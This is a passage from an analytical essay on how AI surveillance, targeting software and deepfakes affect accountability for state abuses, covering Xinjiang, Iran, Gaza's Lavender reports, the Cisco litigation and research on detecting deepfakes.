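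The political scientist Xu Xu set out a general theory of this change in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). A dictator who doesn't know who the committed opponents are has to keep the whole population content, for instance by spending on public services. Surveillance reveals the opponents, and arresting them becomes cheaper than pleasing everyone. Xu tested the idea on Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance systems at different times, using a method called difference-in-differences:

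$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{surveilled}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{not yet surveilled}}$$

Xu found that surveillance increased public security spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced the provision of public goods. The study compared changes in counties that had surveillance with changes in counties that did not. For example, using invented numbers, if arrests of activists rose from two to five in the surveilled counties and from two to three in the others, the estimated effect of surveillance would be two extra arrests. The comparison is only fair if the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, and they would not have if the government installed the systems first wherever it expected trouble.

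*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines records of unrest across China with government contracts for face recognition. Because people protest more on fine days, the study used weather to isolate changes in unrest that were unrelated to official plans. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more face recognition, and that once they had bought more, weather that favoured protest led to less protest there than elsewhere.

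This is good evidence that the technology suppresses unrest, but it doesn't show how. Police may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home. If surveillance also frightened witnesses and reporters, that would be at least as worrying for accountability, and the study would overstate the fall in protest because its records of unrest come from news reports.

Iran has used a similar approach against women who go without a headscarf. Going bareheaded became a common form of protest after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in 2022. In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described an app called Nazer, which police and approved volunteers use to report cars carrying bareheaded women, entering the number plate, place and time. The system texts a warning to the owner, and police can impound the car if the warnings have no effect. The mission also reported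 that the authorities had used drones to watch for bareheaded women and installed face recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran.

Bystanders can't film a text message the way they can film an officer beating a woman in the street. If the woman is in a taxi, the warning may go to the driver, who then has a reason to make her get out, so a private citizen does the enforcing. Some of the equipment may be Chinese, since Kang lists Iran among the countries that buy surveillance technology from China.

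### Target lists in Gaza

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reports what six Israeli intelligence officers said about a program of the same name, which marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, and described the staff as a "rubber stamp". Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the men so that the army could bomb them when they came home to their families.

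At 20 seconds per name, one officer working eight-hour shifts could have cleared all 37,000 names in 26 days. The officers knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that means 10% of the names on the list were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on it. Checking that each target was male would have caught hardly any of those errors.

On the day of publication, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to create kill lists, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024). Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* notes that the IDF did not deny that Lavender existed, but said it did not use AI to identify terrorists. The IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that its tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares this reply with the officers' account.

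Those denials and the officers' testimony conflict less than they seem to. An army can truthfully say that software only supplies information and that an analyst makes every decision, even if the analyst spends 20 seconds on each one. The disagreement is about what people did with the software's output, and the army holds the records that would settle it.

More witnesses have since come forward in the documentary *NAZA*, which draws on 24 anonymous testimonies and is named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Introducing their film in *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The IDF disputed the film's allegations when the Guardian put it online in December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

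Critics say the film inverts the system's purpose. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the army designed the procedure to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* likewise presents AI as a way to assess and reduce collateral damage.

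The doubt about first-hand knowledge is reasonable, because nobody can cross-examine an anonymous witness, though an officer who gave a name might be confessing to a crime. The argument about purpose is weaker. Depending on the limit, software that estimates how many civilians a strike will kill can lead an officer to cancel the strike, or it can produce a record that the number was within the limit. Two officers in Abraham's original report said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

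### Thousands of small decisions

The fullest argument that AI diffused responsibility is Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). Daniel cites a Yedioth Ahronoth account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets. By 10 November, after 35 days, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the 2014 rate.

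Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war apply to each attack separately. Suppose an army carries out 3,000 strikes and expects each to kill five civilians. Each officer who approves a strike accepts five deaths, which may be defensible, but nobody has to justify the total of 15,000. Systems that produce targets by the thousand make it much easier to reach such a total without justifying it.

His claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is less persuasive. Air forces destroyed cities long before AI existed, and he himself reports that the prime minister was willing to bomb without targets. Looser rules about whom the army could hit may explain the rise in strikes as much as software does. If the account of the cabinet discussion is accurate, it is also stronger evidence against a leader than any that could come from a program.

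### Does the law leave a gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do, neither has enough control over it to deserve the blame. He called this the responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch warns of a more practical "accountability gap" in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Victims can't obtain a remedy if a system's design is opaque and military secrecy keeps outsiders from examining it.

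Automation leaves hardly any gap in states' legal responsibility. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, even if an official exceeds instructions. When a Chinese police officer detains a woman because a surveillance system flagged her, the detention counts as China's act, just as it would if he had acted on a neighbour's tip. A company's conduct also counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions. Some wrongs, above all genocide, require proof of intent, but arbitrary detention does not.

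Victims in Xinjiang lack a forum for their claims, for reasons unrelated to software. China does not accept the clause of the Genocide Convention that would let the International Court of Justice hear a case against it. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, but that October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the matter.

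Criminal law is harder to apply when software helps choose targets, because a prosecutor must prove what a particular person intended or knew. If software wrongly lists a man as a fighter, and an officer who believes the list approves a strike on him, the officer does not mean to attack a civilian. The engineer did not choose the man, and the commander may never have heard of him. Command responsibility may not help either, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an honest mistake is not a crime.

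The same difficulty arose before AI, when an army bombed the wrong house on an informer's word, but software changes the scale. A commander who adopts a list of 37,000 names, knowing that a tenth are wrong and that reviewers will spend 20 seconds on each, can expect many wrongful deaths without knowing who the victims will be. Whether that is a crime is unsettled. The International Criminal Court's statute covers a consequence that a person knows will occur "in the ordinary course of events", but its judges have read this as requiring virtual certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians, which would be much easier to prove here.

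Besides mistaken identity, the case involves the families killed beside the targeted men. If the officers' account is right, the army expected these families to be at home, and someone decided in advance how many of them it could kill. Even if Lavender had made no errors, a court would still have to ask whether those expected deaths were clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concluded that the system violates the laws of war.

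An attacker must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for not checking. The argument also applies outside Gaza, because American forces used AI to help select targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, which included the strike on the school in Minab.

The responsibility gap argument fails in Xinjiang because it depends on a machine doing something its users did not foresee or want. The platform recorded Ms. T's phone calls accurately and flagged her as its rules required. Detaining her was unlawful because a call from her sister is not a ground for detention, and the officials who acted on the flag could see that the call was the reason for it.

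### Suing the supplier

Victims who can't hold a government accountable sometimes pursue the companies that equipped it. CIVICUS's *AI Accountability in the Context of Genocide and Occupation* quotes Jalal Abukhater of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, who says that his organisation confronts the companies that assist Israel rather than engaging with Israel itself. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit had stored millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the Israeli military.

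American courts have since become much less useful for this purpose. In 2011 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued Cisco, alleging that it had helped to build Golden Shield, a policing system that officials used to identify, arrest and torture them. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

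In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* blocked suits against companies for aiding abuses under two federal statutes. The first, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law, but the court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under it. The second allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and the court held that this does not cover those who merely help the torturer. The case had gone 15 years without a trial on what Cisco knew or built, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that the justices could have sent it back for lower courts to examine the evidence.

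### What the systems record

Automated systems need written rules and produce lists, contracts and error reports, whereas a policeman acting on a hunch may leave nothing in writing. The Aksu spreadsheet records when and why each person, including Ms. T, was detained, and the batch in which the platform flagged them. The emails about the bug that mislabelled hundreds of people show that the supplier's engineers knew the software could put people at risk of wrongful detention, which contradicts what officers were hearing about computers.

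Records of threshold changes may be especially useful to investigators. If an army ranks people by score and lowers the cutoff on a day when it has run out of targets, the system may record the time of the change and the account that made it. Investigators could compare that entry with the orders issued that day. A record of how long each target stayed on a reviewer's screen could show whether 20-second reviews were typical or one officer's exaggeration. Such logs could also support the IDF's account of careful review, if that account is true.

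Outsiders have seen these records mostly through leaks, and no court ordered the disclosure of either the Aksu list or the emails from Landasoft. An anonymous source in Xinjiang supplied the Aksu list, and Human Rights Watch spent months checking it. Relatives abroad recognised 18 people on the list as immediate family, and two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official blacklist. A freelance journalist, Yael Grauer, passed the Landasoft emails to AP. According to The Independent, reporters compared phone numbers and other details with public information.

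Entries in the app can also be false. Tired officials asked villagers leading questions, then recorded that a man had worked in his fields all week, whether or not he had. A court that treated the platform's data as a reliable account of people's movements would repeat these false entries. The data would be much better evidence of what officials were ordered to look for.

Governments can destroy digital records more easily than a warehouse full of paper. Syria's intelligence files survived the fall of the Assad government partly because there were too many to burn in a hurry. An administrator could delete a target list in minutes, and the vendor may have deleted its copy unless the law requires someone to keep one. Microsoft told Kang that any Landasoft data it once held was gone.

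## Fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication

A government that can't stop a genuine video from getting out can still call it fake, and so can anyone else who dislikes what it shows. The claim is easier to believe now that people make so many fakes. Some fakes invent an abuse that never happened. Others seem to disprove a real one, for example by showing a cheerful crowd in a city where the police have been shooting. Fakes also take up investigators' time, leaving less for genuine footage. All of this happened in or around Iran in the first four months of 2026, and governments were responsible for only part of it.

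### Who does it

Early in 2026 Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in the diaspora, shared an AI-generated video that purported to show political prisoners being taken to a military base to serve as human shields. Alimardani (2026) reports in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* that Iran's judiciary correctly declared the video a fabrication, then used it to dismiss evidence about the mistreatment of political prisoners in general as enemy propaganda.

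During the protests of that winter, a video circulated in Hindi, Arabic and other languages as proof of a huge rally in favour of the Iranian government. DW found that it was synthetic. Many of the faces were indistinct, and at one point a person seemed to step out of the flag the crowd was carrying. The captions favoured the government, but they do not show whether an official, a supporter or someone looking for clicks made the video.

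Floods of synthetic media usually come from many sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that during the 12-day war of June 2025, supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of protests in Tehran, while supporters of Iran shared synthetic videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv. Some of the strike videos still carried the watermark of Google's video generator. The problem was worse in the next war. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) cites the open-source researcher Tal Hagin, who observed in March 2026 that the volume had outpaced what even professional newsrooms could verify.

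Some of the people who fabricate war footage take no side in the conflict. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, said that much of this material is made to earn money from the attention it attracts, and that AI has made it much easier to set up a channel of what looks like war footage. In March 2026 the platform X announced that it would suspend creators from revenue sharing if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so. Alimardani notes that X has published no data on how often it has suspended creators under this policy.

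A large number of fake videos can keep investigators from confirming genuine ones, even if the fakes fool no one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a team can check 20 videos a day and receives 20, half of them genuine. It confirms all ten genuine videos. If 180 more fakes arrive and the team picks 20 of the 200 at random, it will confirm one genuine video on average. Newsrooms often rely on photo agencies to check images, and German law generally lets them do so, but agencies make mistakes. DW reported in March 2026 that many agencies had blocked a supplier called SalamPix or told clients to stop using its pictures after some were found to have been manipulated with AI.

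Opponents of the Iranian government made some of the most prominent denials of genuine evidence. On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for a state-affiliated news agency, and the Guardian and the Telegraph published his work. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from two chatbots, and declared that AI had very likely generated all the photographs. Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps looked nothing like the output of real forensic software. One thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

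Kouchari posted his original and edited pictures side by side. He wrote that he knew even the raw files would not persuade his accusers, and he later deleted the post. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) recounts that in the same weeks, some opposition accounts also claimed that a genuine photograph of children's graves in Minab was AI-generated. People who had heard the Iranian state lie for years were inclined to think it was lying again, and their disbelief benefited the states that were bombing Iran.

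Technical-looking analysis can spread doubt much further than an accusation alone. On 9 March, an account calling itself a research institute posted a thread disputing the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The account used a method that detects uneven compression in an image, but ran it on a screenshot of an Instagram post that included the app's buttons, so the results revealed nothing about the original photograph. More than 600,000 people viewed the thread.

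### The Iranian protests

The protests began on 28 December 2025, when traders in Tehran's bazaar objected to a sudden fall in the currency. On 8 January the authorities cut the internet, and that day and the next, security forces killed very large numbers of protesters. By late April the Iranian human rights news agency HRANA had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths and was examining another 11,744 cases.

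On 10 January a video of bodies at the Kahrizak forensic centre, near Tehran, began to circulate, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak*. Eurovision News Spotlight's journalists also verified three later videos, which an online activist shared on 14 January (*Iran crackdown*, 2026). An AI-generated image that appeared to show hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue also spread widely. Supporters of the government then used the fake to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman standing among the dead at Kahrizak. France 24 verified the photograph by comparing it with videos from the same courtyard, in a report excerpted by TD (2026).

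Whoever made the morgue image may have wanted to help the victims. But the image was useful to government supporters because it was close to the truth. Once someone exposed it, they could point to a proven fake of almost the same scene.

The blackout made fakes more influential because people had so little else to look at. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reported that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated protest videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. A lot of misleading material did not involve AI. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating From Iranian Protests* (2026) found clips from other countries and old recordings among the posts it checked.

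Real evidence was scarce because it was dangerous to collect. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest footage on them. Alimardani's contacts sent her photographs of blood on the pavements of Shiraz that showed only the ground, because the photographers couldn't risk raising their phones. A woman in Tehran told her that she had watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood, but she had no picture. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* examined a picture of such a scene, which users had shared thousands of times, and concluded that AI had very likely made it. The picture may have made the woman's account harder to believe, though she hadn't relied on it.

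People who filmed genuine footage could also be imprisoned for years, whereas someone abroad could fabricate a similar scene in a few minutes. In late December a man filmed a lone protester sitting in a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorbikes. On 1 June he announced that he would go to prison the next day, according to *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*.

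Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how defenders of Iran's government demanded impossible levels of proof for each reported killing but accepted official denials without question. They called videos fake, old or AI-generated, and said nobody could verify who the victims were. The BBC's experts still confirmed hundreds of deaths during the blackout, according to GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* (2026), though that was a small part of the eventual count.

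On April 21st President Donald Trump gave Iran's judiciary another chance to dismiss evidence of abuse as fake when he posted a collage of eight Iranian women with an activist's claim that Iran was about to hang them. The women were real, and human rights groups had documented their arrests or disappearances. But someone had apparently used AI to retouch the photographs, adding smooth skin and stylised black backgrounds, and the claim was wrong about most of the women. Only one, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence, and two were out on bail. The judiciary called the post fake news and said, falsely in Hemmati's case, that the women still facing charges risked prison at most.

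After Trump announced that he had saved the women, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted eight AI-generated portraits of women in hijab, said these women too were about to die, and thanked ChatGPT. The embassy labelled the pictures as AI-generated. It was mocking the idea that pictures of Iranian prisoners prove anything, not trying to fool anyone.

Alimardani argues that the episode made the real women's cases harder to defend. That is plausible but hard to measure. Her most direct evidence of its effect on audiences is one person's reply to authentic footage of Iranian casualties, saying that AI and media manipulation had "made me question everything".

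### A sharper picture of a killing in Minneapolis

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting. According to PolitiFact (2026), news outlets reported that authenticated footage showed an agent removing Pretti's gun from his belt holster. WITNESS writes that bystanders' videos from the city contradicted official statements and forced politicians and institutions to respond.

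Somebody used AI to sharpen one frame of the grainy footage. The resulting picture, which appears to show an agent pointing a gun at Pretti's head, spread across Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads, Space Daily reported. As with sharpened satellite images, the software made up the missing detail. It left a kneeling agent without a head, showed part of a rifle sunk into the road, and replaced the dirt and snow with bare asphalt.

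The picture also obscured what Pretti had in his hand. Some people who saw it said that he was holding a weapon, but analysis of the verified footage showed a phone, according to Energy Daily. Many people probably shared the picture out of anger at the killing, but it gave an argument to those who defended the killing.

On 29 January Senator Dick Durbin displayed the image on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Users on X demanded an apology, and the next day his office admitted that staff had not realised the image had been edited. The broadcaster MS NOW separately aired an AI-enhanced image of Pretti that made him look more attractive, and did not tell viewers it had been altered, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026). Anyone who wanted to dismiss the case could now truthfully say that a senator and a television channel had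 used doctored pictures.

Fact-checkers had trouble describing the image briefly. PolitiFact gave a rating of "False" to the claim that it was a real photo. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) explained that AI had enhanced an image from a genuine video. Both were right, but Full Fact's wording seems safer, because a reader who sees only "False" next to a picture of a shooting may conclude that the shooting was invented.

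WITNESS says that people used the picture to discredit authentic evidence, though it gives no figures for how many rejected the real videos as a result. Gregory himself said Minneapolis affirmed that video can still show what is real. The enhanced picture probably confused the argument about what Pretti was doing but did little to hide that agents had killed him, since several people had filmed the killing.

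AFP found a similar case in the Gulf that March. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that a photograph of a pilot with four fingers on each hand carried an invisible watermark from Google's AI. But AFP's fact-checkers also found a blurry earlier version that appeared to be real, and a video of the same scene, which fitted reports that Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. AI had altered the photograph, but a reader who concluded from the watermark that the event was made up would have been wrong.

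### How fakes weaken a genuine video

The odds that an abuse happened depend on how likely people thought it was beforehand and on how strongly the new evidence favours it. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Suppose an observer who has seen no footage puts the odds that soldiers shot civilians in a certain village at 1:4, which is a probability of 20%. Then a video of the shooting appears. The new odds are

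$$\frac{P(\text{abuse}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{no abuse}\mid\text{video})} = \frac{P(\text{abuse})}{P(\text{no abuse})} \times \frac{P(\text{video}\mid\text{abuse})}{P(\text{video}\mid\text{no abuse})}$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more likely such a video is to appear if the shooting happened than if it did not. If a video would appear 40% of the time after a real shooting and 2% of the time without one, the ratio is 20. If cheap AI raises the second figure to 20%, the ratio falls to 2, even though nobody has altered this video.

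| What the observer has | Calculation | Odds | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No footage | | 1:4 | 20% |
| A video, when fakes are rare | 1:4 × 20 | 5:1 | 83% |
| The same video, when fakes are common | 1:4 × 2 | 1:2 | 33% |
| That video plus an independent source with a ratio of 10 | 1:2 × 10 | 5:1 | 83% |

When fakes are common, a sensible observer who has only a video of a shooting should think the shooting probably did not happen. An independent source, such as a satellite image of fresh graves, can fully restore the observer's confidence that it did. A killing recorded only in one person's video may have no such source.

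The second source has to be independent. In Niloofar Square a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, took pictures of the same scene seconds after Kouchari and from a different position, which would be hard to explain if AI had invented the scene. But the same wire service distributed both men's pictures, so they would do less to persuade someone who suspected the service.

A denial from the accused government should barely change the odds that it is guilty. If a guilty government would deny the shooting 95% of the time and an innocent one always would, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers odds of 5:1 to 4.75:1. The denial helps the government when people give it more weight than that, or when it persuades them that fakes are more common than they are. Someone who has read a lot about deepfakes may treat every video as if its likelihood ratio were 2 when the true figure is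 15, and so reject footage they should believe.

### Does crying "fake" work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether accused politicians gain from calling true stories false. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. All five experiments used written reports, and two also showed some participants the video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented response that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

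Both responses raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for stressing uncertainty and 0.21 for blaming opponents. In the first study, about 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw a claim of misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

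The claims mostly failed against video. Stressing uncertainty had no significant effect in either study, and blaming opponents helped politicians only in the second, by 0.14 standard deviations. That study took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and only 8% of its participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the first. If growing awareness explains the difference, the claim may work better against video today. The comparison between text and video is also slightly unfair, because the politicians called the video a deepfake, which implies that someone made the effort to fabricate it.

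A newer experiment found that politicians clearly benefited from falsely claiming fabrication, even when the evidence was video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the first politician's leadership at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. For the second, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

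But an apology confirms the accusation, and Grohmann and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the politicians had said nothing. Some of the deepfake claim's advantage over an apology may therefore come from the harm done by confessing. The claim made people more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video, but this accounted for only about a sixth of its advantage, which is consistent with that explanation. Schiff and colleagues also found mixed effects on belief. In their last study, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation, but their earlier studies had found no significant effect. A politician can apparently win support without convincing many people that the evidence is fake.

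Participants in both teams' studies judged one embarrassing incident and one reply, not anything like a massacre. They had no grieving families or satellite images to consider, and they didn't live under the government in question, where it might be dangerous to say they believed the video.

Evidence from Sudan comes from a setting closer to war, though it is much less controlled. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his post on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust, while two (1.9%) expressed belief. Many people argued that AI could not yet imitate the insider jokes and overlapping voices in the recording.

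In March 2024 a news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for their distrust involved AI. Far more often they attacked the presenter, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what al-Burhan appeared to say.

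Those replies would have worked just as well against a genuine recording from the same presenter. Mohamed concludes that people mostly judged by their loyalties. Popular replies are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and people don't always post what they believe. But the pattern suggests that Ardol failed largely because his audience already disliked him, so a leader with loyal followers might do much better with the same lie.

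Telling the truth about a fake may not fully restore an innocent party's reputation. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on research in which fact-checks failed to undo all the damage to a politician's reputation. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which a deepfake of a person appearing to confess kept some of its influence even after a warning. A government that forged a dissident's confession could therefore still benefit after experts had exposed the forgery.

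### A third of the caseload

WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media to forensic experts who work for free. WITNESS (2026) said in May 2026 that about a third of the cases it had analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated. Gregory has described that third a little more broadly, including cases in which people deny that an event happened and leave human rights groups to prove that it did.

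The figure shows that the experts regularly handle false accusations of fakery. It does not mean that people call a third of genuine videos fake, or that a third of all accusations are false. Just Security explains that cases arrive because a fact-checker, journalist or researcher was unsure about a file and knew whom to ask. Obvious fakes don't need an expert, and nobody sends in genuine footage that is undisputed.

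The proportion of genuine videos in the experts' caseload is a poor measure of how often people falsely call real footage fake. Suppose a war produces 10,000 genuine videos and people call 100 of them fake. If fact-checkers send the experts ten of those 100, along with 20 real fakes, a third of the caseload is genuine. If people had called 2,000 of the genuine videos fake and fact-checkers had still sent only ten, the proportion would be the same, even though false claims of fabrication would be 20 times as common.

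Gregory estimates that AI-generated material has grown, in about a year, from a small percentage of what fact-checkers deal with to potentially a majority in the Middle East conflicts. The same caution applies here, because fact-checkers look for fakes and so see more of them than other people do. The growth is still striking, unless they greatly changed how they chose cases during that year.

### What AI adds to an old excuse

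Denial sometimes worked before AI. In 2017 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying that "you can forge anything these days". The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, cast doubt on images of police violence in Catalonia by mentioning fake photos. Nigeria's government was still denying the Lekki shootings a year later. Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation did not help a politician significantly more than a plain denial, which fits the view that AI has given liars little more than a new way to phrase a denial.

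Before AI, claims of fabrication also failed when a court had to rule on them. At the European Court of Human Rights, Russia disputed a photograph that placed one of its soldiers near the site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. It pointed to a faint halo around him and suggested that the tanks behind him might all be copies of one vehicle. According to Just Security, the court held in November 2022 that signs of "potential" fakery fell well short of proof.

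AI seems to let governments deny abuses without giving details that investigators can check. When Cameroon's government disowned the Zelevet video, investigators could check its spokesman's claims about the place and the uniforms. If a spokesman says only that AI made a video, investigators have to show that the whole event was real, which takes longer than showing where the video was filmed.

AI also gives people who dismiss genuine evidence real fakes to point to, and gives more people a reason to dismiss it. In Gaza, accounts on the social network Bluesky accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old who was raising money to feed his family, of being an AI creation because the English embroidery on his blanket was garbled. Rigot points out that such misspellings are common on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real, without any government having to dispute it.

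Democratic leaders can use the same vague language. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He did not identify any of the images, so nobody could check whether the ones he meant were fake, though such images may well have existed.

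## How experts, software and courts test footage

Nobody could test Macron's claim because he did not identify a specific image. When someone disputes a particular video, investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol examine the file, the account or person it came from, and the events it shows. Software helps most with the file, which also loses the most evidence when a video is reposted.

### What is left in the file

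The best copy of a video is the one on the phone that recorded it, which normally still has its metadata. Anyone can edit metadata, so investigators compare it with other evidence. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor also leave the same faint noise pattern in everything the camera records, so an expert who has the phone can test whether that pattern appears in the disputed video. But witnesses may be reluctant to hand over their phones in a city where guards search phones for protest footage.

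Investigators more often have a copy from a social media platform. Platforms usually strip out the metadata and compress the video, and every download and repost compresses it again. Investigators can record the copy's hash on the day they download it and use it later to prove that nobody has altered the file since. They can't use the hash to find out what happened to the video before that day.

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether an AI generator made or altered a file. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 video detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence. WaveRep, for example, measures fine detail, where generators tend to leave faint patterns, while D3 measures how the picture changes from frame to frame. Skyra-RL uses a vision-language model, which interprets the scene and explains its verdict in words.

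Compression discards fine detail, including the evidence that the detector WaveRep needs. Before any reposting, WaveRep rated a random fake as more suspect than a random real video 93% of the time. Liu and colleagues then simulated reposting by compressing the same videos repeatedly, with settings they had measured on WhatsApp, TikTok, X and three other platforms. Within five rounds, WaveRep's score had fallen close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Another detector, D3, never performed well, but its score stayed at about 69% however many times they compressed the videos.

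A detector can fail on video from a new generator, even without compression, because the generator leaves different traces from those the detector was trained to find. The detector Skyra-RL scored 74% on an established set of test videos and 63% on a new set of uncompressed videos, which came from newer generators and showed different kinds of scenes.

Camera flaws cause the opposite mistake, in which a detector flags real footage as fake. A phone that keeps losing focus or films in dim light produces flicker and grain that resemble a generator's errors. D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher for real videos with such flaws than for other real videos. Someone who films soldiers at night from behind a curtain will probably produce footage with these flaws.

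### Accuracy outside the laboratory

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Open-source detectors that had been almost perfect on academic test sets did little better than guessing. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images.

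The audio figure is probably too high because the team labelled some recordings using the same kind of software it was testing. When it could not trace a recording to a source, it called the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The team also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the results provide little evidence of how well the software works on footage of a burning village or a distant airstrike.

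Audio detectors that the team had retrained on part of the collection were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which a forger can add in seconds.

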